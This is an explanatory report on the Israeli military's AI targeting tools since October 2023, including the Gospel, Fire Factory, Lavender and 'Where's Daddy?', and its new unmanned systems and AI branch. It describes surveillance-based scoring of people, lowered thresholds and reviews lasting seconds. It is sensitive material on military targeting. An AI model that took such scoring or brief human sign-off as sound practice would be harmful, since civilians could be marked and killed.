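# The Israeli military's use of AI in war since October 2023 and its new branch for unmanned systems and AI

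## The new branch, the wars behind it and how a strike is decided

On 8 September 2026 Lieutenant General Eyal Zamir, chief of staff of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), announced a new military branch for "unmanned systems and artificial intelligence". It is to develop robotic systems for land, air and sea that can work beside crewed forces or carry out missions on their own, according to JNS's *IDF to launch new branch dedicated to AI, unmanned systems* (2026), which draws on an IDF statement. Zamir ordered that the branch be inaugurated at Hanukkah, which began on the evening of 4 December 2026. Some of the press call it the "AI and autonomous warfare branch", as in the headline of Swan's *Robotics wars* (2026).

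Until now the ground forces, air force and navy have each run their own unmanned vehicles and AI tools, as L'Orient Today's *Israeli army to launch 'unmanned systems and AI' branch* notes. During three years of war Israeli troops sent drones and remote-controlled vehicles into Gaza and Lebanon. Israeli intelligence officers have said that software also proposed buildings to bomb and marked people as suspected fighters. Zamir's speech was mostly about the vehicles, although most of the public criticism has been about the software.

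### The wars since October 2023

- Gaza, from 7 October 2023. Hamas and allied groups killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel, and Israel responded with air strikes and a ground invasion. A ceasefire took effect on 10 October 2025.
- Lebanon, 8 October 2023 to 27 November 2024. Israel exchanged fire across the border with Hezbollah, the Lebanese movement that Iran backs, then bombed and invaded the south in autumn 2024.
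- Iran, 13 to 24 June 2025. Israel calls this twelve-day war Operation Rising Lion.
- Iran, from 28 February 2026. The United States and Israel attacked together; the Israeli name is Operation Roaring Lion.
- Lebanon, 2026. War with Hezbollah resumed during the Iran crisis, and the two governments agreed a conditional ceasefire in early June.

The ceasefire in Gaza has reduced the killing but not ended it. By 26 November 2026 the territory's health ministry had counted 74,772 Palestinian dead since October 2023 and 1,705 since the ceasefire, according to Anadolu's *19 Palestinians dead, 48 injured in Israeli attacks on Gaza despite ceasefire*. Israeli attacks killed at least five more people on 1 December, shortly after Israel's security cabinet approved a small international force for Gaza, according to DeCamp's (2026) *Israeli Attacks in Gaza Kill at Least Five Palestinians*. That article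 was written for a campaigning anti-war site and draws partly on Reuters reporting.

The situation in Lebanon looks similar. Israel bombed dozens of towns and villages the day after the June announcement, according to Al-Monitor's *Israeli strikes in south Lebanon continue despite US-brokered ceasefire* (2026). Under a US-brokered plan, Israeli troops have since begun to withdraw in phases while the Lebanese army confiscates Hezbollah's weapons in parts of the south. Yet Israel and Hezbollah were still fighting in early September over a hill called Ali Taher, where Hezbollah repeatedly sent drones against Israeli soldiers, according to PBS News' *Months after ceasefire, Israel and Hezbollah battle over a strategic hill* (2026). Arab News' *Israeli strikes hit southern Lebanon as drones fly over Beirut* (2026) cites Lebanese media reports of further Israeli strikes, and of drones over Beirut,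 on 30 November.

The June 2025 war with Iran ended in a ceasefire that held until February 2026. By July 2026 Israel's defence ministry was referring to Operation Roaring Lion in the past tense, but in early November the press was still assessing reports of progress between Washington and Tehran towards a political settlement.

### Who does what

The chief of staff heads the General Staff, the IDF's high command, which includes the commanders of the air force, navy and ground forces. A seat on it carries high status. On 2 December 2026, Zamir said a new space branch would eventually become an independent command with its own major general on the General Staff, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Eyal Zamir warns how AI 'allows enemies to narrow tech gaps'*.

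Military Intelligence supplies most of the information behind a strike. Its Unit 8200 intercepts calls, messages and other signals, and built many of the AI tools that journalists have described. Unit 9900 handles images, including satellite images. *IMOD Director General Visit to IDF's Unit 9900* (Israel Ministry of Defense, 2026) reports that the ministry's director general, Amir Baram, toured the unit in July 2026, and that the visit focused on what Israel had done from space during Operation Roaring Lion.

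The air force drops most of the bombs and flies the larger drones. The ground forces have their own smaller drones and robots, and are forming two infantry battalions, in the Golani and Nahal brigades, that will specialise in drones, robotics, surveillance and precision weapons (The Jerusalem Post, *IDF to form specialized infantry battalions within Golani, Nahal brigades*).

The defence ministry, which is outside the chain of command, pays for research and buys equipment. In January 2025 it set up an AI and Autonomy Administration, which brings together military technology units, researchers, defence companies and startups, as CTech reports in *IDF to create new branch for AI and autonomous warfare*. Eyal Zamir, then the ministry's director general, initiated it. According to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Establishes AI and Autonomy Administration* (2025), the administration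 has the lead in research, development and "force build-up" in AI and autonomy for every branch of the military. This role overlaps a good deal with the task Zamir has now given the new branch.

There are other overlaps. According to *The IDF creates AI and robot forces* (2026), from the Russian-language site NEWSru.co.il, the branch is meant to put the whole field under one structure. But in October the IDF chose a brigadier general to head a separate robotics division in its Depth Command, the headquarters for operations far from Israel's borders. Ben Kimon's Hebrew report for the news site Ynet, *The establishment of the space and robotics divisions* (2026), does not connect that division with the new branch. The directorate for communications and cyber defence also has its own new AI division, according to The Yeshiva World's *AI REVOLUTION* (2026). It is therefore not obvious from the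 branch's name who will answer for the software that helps choose targets.

### One strike from start to finish

The IDF keeps its exact procedure for deciding on a strike secret, but the broad sequence is common to modern militaries. Suppose analysts suspect that rockets are stored in the basement of an apartment block.

They start from intercepted calls, drone video, satellite images and informants' reports. No staff could listen to or look at all of this, so programs first transcribe and translate speech, pick out vehicles or faces in pictures, and sort the results by apparent importance. The IDF trains its own people to build such programs. Ynetnews' *Meet the IDF's new AI researchers reshaping military intelligence and operations* describes a six-week course whose twenty latest graduates will develop tools for analysing text, sound and images. The need for such tools will probably grow.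 According to The Jerusalem Post, Avi Berger, who heads the ministry's space work, said in December 2026 that Israel would launch hundreds of satellites over the next few years and would need AI to handle what they collect.

Next, someone proposes the block as a target. An analyst can do this unaided, or software can compare many buildings with the records of known military sites and list those that resemble them most. Either way, the proposal needs a location, a reason and the evidence for it.

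A person then reviews the proposal. The reviewer might ask whether the evidence is recent, and whether the men in the video were unloading rockets or flour. Software influences this review indirectly, since it may already have determined which evidence the reviewer sees. How long the reviewer spends is one of the main disputes about the war in Gaza. According to L'Orient Today, intelligence officers told the Israeli outlets +972 and Local Call that the check took only a few seconds for many low-ranking suspects. A target that passes can go into the target bank, the stock of approved targets that a military keeps ready to strike.

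The planners must also estimate how many civilians the attack would kill. Software can calculate this, sometimes crudely. For example, if forty people lived in the block before the war and a quarter of the neighbourhood's mobile phones are still active there, a simple model estimates that ten people are inside. It misses a displaced family that moved in last week with no working phone. Planners also choose a bomb and a fuse at this stage, and programs can simulate how much of the building would collapse. They then compare the expected civilian deaths with the civilian-harm limit, which is the highest number at which a commander may approve a given kind of strike.

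A military lawyer may now advise on whether the attack would be lawful. Software could retrieve rules or earlier cases for the lawyer, but even a careful legal opinion will be wrong if facts in the file, such as the estimate of ten residents, are wrong.

A commander approves or refuses the strike, usually a more senior one when expected civilian harm is higher. At this stage, software can rank the waiting targets and match them with available aircraft and bombs. When a target may move or disappear within minutes, officers compress several of these steps, which makes a fast recommendation more useful to them but harder to check.

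Finally, a pilot, a drone crew or a gunner attacks. Guidance software steers the weapon, and in an autonomous weapon, software would also pick what to hit. Afterwards, analysts study new images and intercepts to judge whether the strike destroyed the rockets and whom it killed. Programs can compare images from before and after the strike, but an image of a roof shows little about the people under the rubble. This last step is important because nobody will correct a model that estimated ten deaths unless someone finds out that the strike killed fourteen people.

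### Decision support, remote control and autonomy

A decision-support system gives a person information or a recommendation but does not fire. The program that proposed the apartment block would be one. According to JNS's *IDF establishes AI unit to preserve information advantage on the battlefield*, an IDF unit called Alumot develops platforms to bring quickly processed information to soldiers in the field. Those platforms would also be decision-support systems.

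The operator of a remotely steered vehicle is somewhere else but still makes the decisions. L'Orient Today mentions armoured vehicles that the IDF has filled with explosives and driven by remote control in Gaza and Lebanon. Such vehicles may contain no AI. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. The Israeli-made Harpy drone is the standard example. It circles over an area, searches for radar signals and dives onto a radar it detects, without an operator having chosen that radar.

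Decision support and autonomous weapons can both use AI, but they raise different concerns. With decision support, a person may approve the system's suggestions without exercising judgement. An autonomous weapon doesn't wait for approval after launch, so a commander has to exercise that judgement beforehand, when choosing the area, the time and the kind of target. A machine can also mix the types, as when a drone navigates by itself but waits for a human order to shoot.

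Official statements don't make clear which systems choose their own targets. In December 2025 Yaron Sarig, head of the ministry's AI and autonomy programme, said that tens of thousands of autonomous systems, from drone swarms to ground robots, had served on the battlefield, CTech reports. These systems did not necessarily choose their own targets. Zamir said that future systems will operate "alongside manned combat teams or in independent missions", in CTech's English translation. NEWSru.co.il translates the last words into Russian as "autonomous missions". The phrase could mean weapons that select targets or just remotely steered robots with no infantry nearby, and Zamir's speech doesn't specify which.

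### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Critics and defenders of the IDF's systems appeal to the same three rules of the law of war, which are set out most fully in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Israel has not joined that treaty, but it accepts the core of these rules as customary law, which binds every state.

The rule of distinction requires attackers to direct their attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. When software marks people as fighters, whether an attack on them follows this rule depends on whom the label covers. For example, the law does not necessarily allow a soldier to kill someone who pays Hamas salaries.

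Even when a target is lawful, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The test is what a reasonable commander would have expected with the information available at the time, so a high death toll does not by itself prove a breach. The law does not set a number of acceptable civilian deaths. Ten expected deaths might be lawful in a strike on one rocket store and unlawful in a strike on another, so a fixed limit on civilian harm cannot replace a judgement about the particular strike.

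Precautions in attack are the practical duties that come with the other two rules. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and timing that reduce civilian harm, give effective warning unless circumstances prevent it, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. In the apartment block, that could mean using a smaller bomb or striking when most residents are out. Defenders of the software argue that it lets officers check more sources before they strike. Critics answer that armies tend to use the time saved to carry out more strikes. The same program can have both effects, depending on how commanders use it.

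### Why the evidence is uneven

Journalists in Israel must submit reports on many security matters to a military censor before publication, and the IDF often withholds the names of officers in sensitive posts. Ben Kimon identifies the head of the robotics division only as Brigadier General Y. During the war Israel kept foreign reporters out of Gaza except on trips with the army, which made it hard to compare a target file with what the bomb hit.

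Most of what the public knows about the targeting software therefore comes from anonymous soldiers and intelligence officers. They had reason to withhold their names because disclosing secrets is a crime. Some had first-hand knowledge that official statements would not include. But readers cannot question them, and an officer who worked in one place for some months may not know what happened elsewhere. Their testimony deserves more weight when several people describe the same practice separately, or when a document supports it.

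The IDF's denials need equally close reading. If an officer approves every target, a spokesperson can truthfully say that software does not choose targets, without saying how long the officer looked at each one. Published documents rarely provide that information. Most are press releases, like the defence ministry's on its AI and Autonomy Administration, which set out aims and contain no error rates.

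News outlets differ on when the new branch was set up. On 2 November 2026 The Yeshiva World wrote that the IDF had established it. A month later, Sky News Arabia's *The Israeli army prepares to create a military command for the space division* (2026) still described efforts to establish it. The second account fits the Hanukkah date better, and the first may have mistaken the decision to create the branch for its opening.

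The hardest thing to establish is whether the software caused particular deaths. The health ministry's totals for Gaza do not separate fighters from civilians, let alone deaths in strikes that began with a software recommendation from deaths in strikes that began with an analyst's suspicion. An officer's testimony that a program proposed thousands of targets is evidence of the program's output, but showing that a particular family died because of it requires further evidence about the strike that killed them.

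## The Gospel: software that proposes buildings to bomb

In the example of the apartment block, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) would be the program that proposed the block. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), it generates lists of buildings and other structures to attack, while a separate tool, Lavender, rates people. The IDF (2024) describes the Gospel more modestly in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, a statement it updated in October 2026. The IDF says the tool combines data from separate databases and suggests objects for an analyst to examine more closely because they are more likely than others to be linked to an armed group.

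The most detailed description of how the Gospel works is in *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation based on documents and accounts from more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. Israeli intelligence keeps its material in one repository, which soldiers call "the pool". It holds intercepted calls and messages, satellite pictures, phone numbers, social media profiles, and signals from drones, F-35 aircraft and underground seismic monitors. Hundreds of algorithms search this material, each with a narrow job. Engineers trained one to scan thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging when it buried a rocket. A former officer said this cut a week of work to thirty minutes.

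The Gospel gathers these algorithms' estimates. When analysts query it, it returns the coordinates of suspected tunnels, rockets and other sites. *Israel's Targeting AI*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, notes that, according to press accounts, each recommendation comes with a likely number of civilian casualties. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, told the American military-technology association AFCEA in an interview for *Targeting Tomorrow* that some of the logic is "as simple as if/then". How the system weighs different clues is secret, and the IDF's statement gives no error rate.

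### From suggestion to target

The IDF says the analyst independently examines the basis of each suggestion and decides whether the object meets the legal definition of a military objective. An authorised intelligence officer must then approve it, and an operational commander decides separately whether to strike. The IDF gave a similar answer in February 2024 to a freedom-of-information request from the Association for Civil Rights in Israel (ACRI). According to the summary in ACRI's *Examining the use of "The Gospel" System*, the IDF said that the software shows analysts the information behind each recommendation and that at least one other party reviews the analyst's decision.

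These rules don't specify how long anyone must spend on a building. In spring 2023, before the war, the IDF was proud of its speed. It could confirm a new target in three minutes, down from 24 hours, according to Bob (2023), in *Inside the IDF's Intelligence Target Bank Headquarters*. During the war, about 300 soldiers worked in the target centre around the clock, and vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender took between three minutes and five hours, according to The Washington Post. Three minutes might be enough to vet a rocket launcher in an open field, but it is hard to see how it could be enough for a block of flats.

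Analysts could click through to the information behind a prediction, but the reports sent to commanders did not distinguish an algorithm's findings from a human source's. "Everything was treated as the same," a former senior official told the Post. So an officer could give the second approval, which is the IDF's main safeguard against an analyst's mistake, without knowing that the report relied on an algorithm's prediction.

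The IDF denies that its tools "select or generate targets on their own". But on 2 November 2023 its spokesperson announced that Habsora used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace", as quoted in +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*. Both statements can be true if "target" means an approved object in the denial and a proposal in the announcement. People use the word in both senses throughout the debate, which makes counts of targets ambiguous.

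### Why the IDF wanted more targets

Intelligence sources told +972 that the air force ran out of targets of military value in earlier Gaza campaigns, after three weeks of fighting in 2014 and ten days in 2021. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uses AI to strike over 11,000 terror target in Gaza* (2023) explains that pilots had by then hit most of the sites in the target bank, and Hamas had moved people and weapons out of others. Mimran told AFCEA that human teams could not find new targets fast enough, so the army would "settle" for weaker intelligence, and that he had seen this lead to violations of the law of war.

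The Military Intelligence Directorate responded by founding a Targets Center in March 2019, according to JNS's *IDF identifies ‘as many targets in a month as it did in a year’* (2022). Other accounts call it the targets directorate or division. Its hundreds of soldiers and analysts worked with software that used data from sensors the IDF mostly already had.

The IDF says it first used the Gospel operationally in Operation Guardian of the Walls, the eleven-day war of May 2021. Officers afterwards promoted the campaign as the first AI war. But the bombing of Hamas's tunnels only partly worked, as an intelligence official later conceded to The Jerusalem Post, and Hamas repaired many of the tunnels and used them again in 2023.

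### Unit 8200 and its internal critics

Much of the technology came from Unit 8200, which had been experimenting with data science for more than seven years when Yossi Sariel took command in February 2021. Sariel had set out a programme in *The Human-Machine Team*, a book he published under a pen name after a sabbatical at the US National Defense University. The book proposed that armies collect people's digital trails to build target banks of thousands of suspects, and that machines "blast open" the "human bottleneck" that slows the choice of targets in war. It also predicted that technology could replace 80% of foreign-language intelligence analysts within five years.

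The Washington Post reported that Sariel reorganised the unit along these lines. By October 2023, 60% of its staff worked in engineering and technical roles, twice the share of a decade earlier. The unit had cut Arabic specialists and removed several leaders it considered resistant to AI. Some former commanders worried about a "religious attitude toward AI". They doubted the algorithms' accuracy and thought colleagues gave the predictions too much weight.

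Two former senior commanders said the focus on AI was a significant reason why Hamas surprised Israel on 7 October. They said the unit's old culture let a junior analyst take a warning straight to its top commanders. But an analyst who had found Hamas's plan for breaking into Israel could not get a meeting with them in time.

That last claim is difficult to assess. Intelligence services missed surprise attacks long before they had machine learning, and critics who lost an internal argument may be inclined to blame those who won it. The IDF's own checks give more support to the complaint about accuracy. One internal audit found that some systems for processing Arabic failed to interpret key slang, and another found that a language tool's predictions were less accurate than a human officer's. Such errors would pass into the Gospel with everything else in the pool. Sariel declined to comment.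 The IDF told the Post that, "if anything", the tools had reduced collateral damage and made a human-led process more accurate.

### What the figures count

The best-known figure comes from Aviv Kochavi, chief of staff until January 2023. In Ynetnews' *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*, an interview from June 2023, Kochavi said that the IDF used to produce 50 targets in Gaza in a year, and that in May 2021 the new "machine" produced 100 in a day, half of which the IDF attacked. Some of the implied 730-fold increase would have happened without any software, because the comparison is between a quiet year, when analysts worked through each file slowly, and the busiest days of a war, when fighters reveal themselves by shooting.

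Kochavi's earlier claim was much smaller. In 2022, as chief of staff, he told a conference that the directorate now produced in "a month or two" what used to take a year, making it six to twelve times as fast. The Jerusalem Post gave a similar ratio in November 2023, reporting about 100 targets found and approved in ten days of work, compared with 10 before 2019. Mimran's estimate falls in between. In OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), Mimran estimates that twenty officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, while the Gospel and related systems can suggest around 200 in ten to twelve days. That is at least fifty times as fast, but it compares officers' finished targets with unchecked suggestions.

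The figures for May 2021 also disagree with each other. A data-science commander in Unit 8200, Colonel Yoav, said that digital methods "helped produce 200 new target assets" in the whole operation, The Jerusalem Post reported. That is about 20 a day, a fifth of Kochavi's number. The Washington Post, citing a talk by an 8200 commander, apparently the same one, wrote that data science helped the IDF hit 450 targets. Perhaps the larger number includes old targets that the software helped to locate again. Kochavi's figure of 100 a day is also hard to reconcile with the accounts of +972's sources, who remembered the air force running out of worthwhile targets in the same war. If the machine was producing that many, those officers must have thought many of them were worth little.

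By the IDF's count, it struck more than 12,000 targets between the start of the war in October 2023 and early November. Some of the press treated this as a count of what the AI had produced, and The Washington Post wrote that the Gospel had helped to bomb all of them. But The Times of Israel's *IDF says it's using AI to quickly identify and strike new Hamas targets* distinguished the 12,000 targets struck since the war began from some 1,200 new targets that the centre had identified since the ground offensive started the week before. The latter figure works out to roughly 170 a day, close to the daily average of 150 in Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy*.

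The IDF's *Operational Targets* (2024) reports that by 2 April 2024 the military had struck approximately 32,000 targets in Gaza from the air and had newly marked just over 3,600 during the war through the target centre. At 150 a day, the centre would have passed 3,600 by the end of October 2023. Either its output fell steeply after the first weeks or the IDF was counting something narrower, and the IDF doesn't explain which. The totals also fit badly with a senior intelligence official's claim, in The Jerusalem Post, that the IDF was generating and striking 90% of the targets "in real-time". Even if aircraft hit all 3,600, they would be only about a ninth of the 32,000.

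The Gospel may have contributed to more than a ninth of the bombing. It may have helped to fill the target bank before the war or to recheck old entries, and field units might have used related tools without the centre recording the result. Still, the IDF's own numbers do not support the idea that software newly selected most of the targets the IDF bombed.

### The charge that volume became the aim

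+972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published their investigation at the end of November 2023. They had spoken to seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, all anonymous, and compared what they heard with Palestinian testimony and the IDF's public statements. Their sources divided the targets into four groups:

- tactical targets, such as rocket launchers, weapons stores and armed squads;
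- underground targets, mostly tunnels, some of which run beneath homes;
- "power targets", meaning residential towers and public buildings, which the army bombed partly so that shocked civilians would put pressure on Hamas;
- family homes, which the army bombed to kill one resident whom it suspected of being a fighter.

According to the sources, the Gospel automatically recommended, among other things, attacks on the homes of suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. One former intelligence officer said that it enabled a "mass assassination factory" that put the emphasis "on quantity and not on quality". The officer said a person would look at each target before the attack but "need not spend a lot of time" on it. Someone who had worked in the targets division described working from a checklist with no time to go into depth, and said "we are judged according to how many targets we manage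 to generate."

The IDF Spokesperson replied that the army follows international law, attacks military targets and not civilians, and faces an enemy that uses civilians as human shields. The spokesperson also said the army had made more than 25,000 live phone calls to warn people during the war, but did not answer questions about particular attacks. *Beyond The Headlines* (2024), a legal commentary on the IDF's systems, attributes the "factory" reading partly to misunderstandings of how militaries work.

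The strength of the testimony varies with the speaker and the subject. The account of the checklist comes from inside the targets division and is direct evidence of how it rewarded its staff. Much of the material on power targets comes from people who had worked on them in previous wars, when the rules required the army to evacuate a building before striking it. The security official who described the marking of every Hamas member's home in the new war prefaced the description with "to my understanding".

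The IDF itself stated on 11 October 2023 that 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it had bombed in the first five days were power targets. It's much less clear that AI had anything to do with this. "Hamas is everywhere in Gaza," a former intelligence official told +972, so anyone who wants to turn a high-rise into a target will find a way. Analysts had been doing that by hand since at least 2014. What changed in October 2023 was how many such buildings commanders were willing to bomb, and whether they emptied them first.

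### Fire Factory: from approved targets to a raid

In July 2023 Bloomberg reported that the IDF was using a second AI system, Fire Factory, to plan air raids. According to the report, carried by The Japan Times (2023), the program takes data about targets the military has already approved, calculates munition loads, ranks thousands of targets, assigns them to aircraft and drones, and proposes a schedule. An IDF official said that human operators vet and approve the individual targets and the raid plans.

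The military first used the system in combat in 2021, according to IEMed (2025), a Mediterranean research institute. Mimran describes it differently, as a tool that sorts incoming information into possible threats before the Gospel turns them into proposals. Bloomberg's version seems more reliable because it relies on IDF officials and gives specific details. The Jerusalem Post reported that early in the Gaza war the target centre also built Benji, an app that immediately assigns a bomb, missile or shell to a target. It also reported that a system called LOCHEM planned the waves of attacks on Iran in 2026.

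Planning software like Fire Factory has attracted little criticism, perhaps because it doesn't choose whom to attack. But it shortens the time between approval and attack, and it will schedule a strike just as efficiently if the target file is out of date or wrong.

### Does faster target production cause more destruction?

The pace of bombing in 2023 was certainly new. +972 collected official and press figures for Israel's campaigns in Gaza, from which a daily average follows:

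| Campaign | Targets struck | Days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cast Lead (from December 2008) | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| Pillar of Defense (2012) | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| Protective Edge (2014) | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| Guardian of the Walls (2021) | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| War from 7 October 2023, to 10 November | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

Critics attribute what the last row shows to the software. They argue that the IDF used to run out of targets, AI removed that limit, and more bombing followed. Suchman, a scholar of how people work with machines, writes of the "algorithmic intensification of military killing machines".

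The argument that faster target production causes more strikes holds only if the air force can strike more targets than the army approves. Suppose that the software suggests 300 buildings a day, reviewers approve 100, and the air force can hit 60. If the software then suggests 600, the air force still hits 60, and commanders have more targets to choose from. But if reviewers had been approving only 30 of the 300, half of the air force's capacity was idle. Doubling the suggestions could then double the bombing, provided that reviewers keep approving the same share and commanders want to use every target they get.

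Two people familiar with the operation told The Washington Post that the target bank ran low after the first wave of bombing, and that the Gospel refilled it quickly enough for the campaign to continue uninterrupted. The army also seems to have used a large share of the targets the Gospel produced. Kochavi put the share at half in 2021, and a former senior officer told The Jerusalem Post in 2025 that on some days in the current war the IDF had 400 new targets and hit half of them the same day.

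The timing of the bombing, however, does not fit the critics' argument well. The bombing was heaviest in the opening weeks, when the air force was working through a bank of targets that intelligence officers had built up over years. A senior officer in charge of that bank had said before the war that the IDF could now generate targets faster than it attacked them. If so, the supply of targets had already stopped limiting the bombing. The air force had also been expanding separately, and well before 2019 it was planning for a tenfold rise in the number of targets it could hit at once, according to Levitt's *Israeli Air Force Re-Organization Aims for Expanded Capacity*. The bombing later fell below its October level, even though the software could keep supplying targets. Between 10 November and 2 April the IDF's totals rose by about 17,000, or some 118 a day, which is roughly the pace of 2014.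 The two totals may not count quite the same things, and there was less left to bomb by then.

Orders probably explain more of the early pace of bombing than software does. On 9 October the IDF's spokesperson said the emphasis was "on damage and not on accuracy", and the air force's chief of staff said it was attacking whole neighbourhoods "on a large scale and not in a surgical manner". With those orders, the army would still have bombed heavily without the Gospel. In 2014 it struck more than 100 targets a day for 51 days, although its own officers said it had run out of good targets after three weeks.

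The critics have a stronger argument about which targets the IDF hits. When finding one suspect took weeks, intelligence staff reserved the effort for senior commanders. Once it became easier, they could pursue what The Jerusalem Post calls "lower-level targets", which the newspaper presents as an achievement. But bombing the home of a junior fighter brings a much smaller military advantage than bombing a commander's, and may kill just as many neighbours. So automation could make the average strike harder to justify even if the total number of strikes never rose. That would happen only if commanders also accepted those deaths, since no program decides how much civilian harm to allow. Steven Feldstein, who studies military AI at the Carnegie Endowment, told The Washington Post that the higher death toll comes from combining a lowered threshold for civilian casualties with faster targeting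 by systems of doubtful accuracy.

Defenders reply that the same speed could save lives. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* accepts that machine learning could in theory help analysts assess targets more rigorously. Mimran told AFCEA that the Gospel's two-hundredth target is as good as its first, so the army no longer has to settle for poor intelligence late in a war. But Mimran also told The Washington Post that AI was a game-changer for pace, and said "I don't think so" about its effect on quality.

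The monthly share of the Gospel's suggestions that analysts rejected would be the most useful figure here. If they rejected many in the summer of 2023 and few that November, the review had weakened just as the bombing increased. A steady rate would be good evidence for the IDF's account. Kochavi's "half" is a different figure, the share of finished targets that the IDF attacked, and ACRI's summary of the army's answer gives no rejection rate.

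## Lavender: software that marks people as suspected fighters

Lavender rates people, while the Gospel proposes places to bomb. The public first learned of Lavender on 3 April 2024 from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war said they had first-hand experience of using AI to produce human targets. Fortune (2024) noted that +972 also gave their accounts to the Guardian, so the Guardian's coverage isn't independent confirmation.

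According to the officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score for how likely they were to be a fighter. People above a certain score became targets after a check that took seconds, and a second program signalled when a targeted man was at home. The air force then bombed the house, usually at night, with his family inside. RUSI cautions that nobody can fully judge these claims unless the IDF opens its systems. Its analyst had argued after the first reports on the Gospel that such a model had a limited role, but later wrote that the reporting on Lavender challenged many assumptions.

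### From known fighters to a score for everyone

In Israel's earlier wars in Gaza, a "human target" was a senior commander whom the army was prepared to kill at home even with civilians nearby. An officer had to cross-check the evidence that the person was senior, find their address and phone number, and establish when they were home. That was practical for a few dozen people. After 7 October the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a human target, whatever their rank, but it had no such information on most of them. A senior officer, B., told Abraham that "we didn't know who the junior operatives were" because Israel hadn't routinely tracked them before the war.

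The army used Lavender to fill that gap. Engineers gave it information about known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, and it learned which characteristics they had in common. It then searched for those characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people and scored almost every one of them from 1 to 100. Yossi Sariel's book *The Human-Machine Team*, which doesn't name Lavender, gives examples of what might raise such a score: sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months, and moving house often. If Lavender relied on clues like the last two, they would have become much less reliable once the war began, because people fleeing bombing move repeatedly and lose or swap their phones.

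Woodcock, an international lawyer, and Rehak, a computer scientist, call the method positive-unlabelled learning in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026). Engineers usually train a classifier on examples of both classes, such as spam and non-spam emails. Here they have a small group of confirmed fighters and a very large group of people whose status nobody has established, some of whom are also fighters. The program learns what sets the confirmed group apart and measures how closely everyone else resembles it. Because the engineers have no ready-made set of confirmed non-fighters on which to count false alarms, someone has to check flagged names by hand to find the error rate.

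The confirmed group may also have included people who were not Hamas operatives. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers, in the training data. If so, the program would have learned to flag people whose communications resembled those of rescue workers.

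The best evidence for the basic mechanism is a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, rather than the six officers' accounts. In the lecture, Colonel Yoav of Unit 8200 described a machine that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to lists of known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," the colonel said, adding that people make the final decisions. +972 obtained footage and slides of the lecture. But the colonel may have been describing a predecessor of Lavender, because the army first used that machine in May 2021, and Abraham writes that the army developed Lavender for the war that began in 2023.

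The threshold determines how many people the program marks. B. said that on days when the officers ran out of people with high enough scores, they "attacked at a lower threshold", and that superiors shouted at them for more targets. The well-known figure of 37,000 is the number of people Lavender marked at its peak, not the number the IDF bombed. B. said that "the numbers changed all the time".

It also isn't clear what a high score means. Abraham describes it as the likelihood that someone is active in a military wing, while Woodcock speaks of membership in or closeness to a militant group. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a paper on military decision-support systems, describes it as the likelihood that a person poses a threat. These definitions differ in whom they could cover, since a battalion commander's brother may be very close to Hamas's military wing without belonging to it or threatening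 anyone.

### Twenty seconds per person

At first, officers used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people it had selected, and found that it had identified 90% of them correctly. The army then approved its sweeping use. From that point, the sources said, officers were to treat Lavender's output essentially as an order, and did not have to ask why it had marked a person or look at the underlying intelligence.

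For suspected junior fighters, the only remaining identity check was an officer listening to make sure the target was a man, since Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their military wings. B. spent about 20 seconds on each person, checked dozens a day, and described having "zero added value as a human". Approving a strike involved more than this check, because it also required an estimate of civilian deaths.

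At 20 seconds each, 37,000 reviews take about 206 hours, which is very little work for an army. If the 300 soldiers whom The Washington Post placed in the target centre had shared it, each would have finished in 41 minutes. At three minutes per person, the shortest time the Post reported for vetting a recommendation, each soldier would have needed about six hours, and at an hour per person, about fifteen eight-hour shifts. The comparison is rough, because many of those soldiers had other jobs and the list kept changing. But it suggests that the army had enough staff for much longer reviews and decided that junior suspects weren't worth the time. One source who defended the practice said that with a junior militant, "you don't want to invest manpower and time in it."

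If a fighter had given his phone to his wife, the officer checking the target's sex would hear a woman's voice and drop the target. But if he had given it to his son or brother, the officer would hear a man, and the air force would bomb the wrong man and his family. B. said that this happened often and accounted for most of Lavender's mistakes. The check would also miss other errors that sources described, such as marking police officers, militants' relatives, or men who shared a name and nickname with an operative.

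A longer review wouldn't have caught everything. Edakoth, Howard and Shuggi (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, gave 801 people pairs of faces that commercial face-recognition programs had wrongly matched. The reviewers caught some of the errors, but fewer when the program used a stricter threshold, which makes sense because the wrong matches that pass a stricter threshold are the most convincing ones. Checking a suspect's file is a different task, but it probably has the same problem, because anyone Lavender scores highly will have a file that looks like a fighter's.

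### Where's Daddy?

To bomb a marked person, the army needed a location as well as a name and phone number. Its surveillance systems could link nearly everyone in Gaza to a family house, and several programs tracked marked people and alerted an officer when they went home. Only one of these programs, "Where's Daddy?", has been publicly named. Officers copied names into it from the lists that the targeting software produced, a practice one source called "broad hunting".

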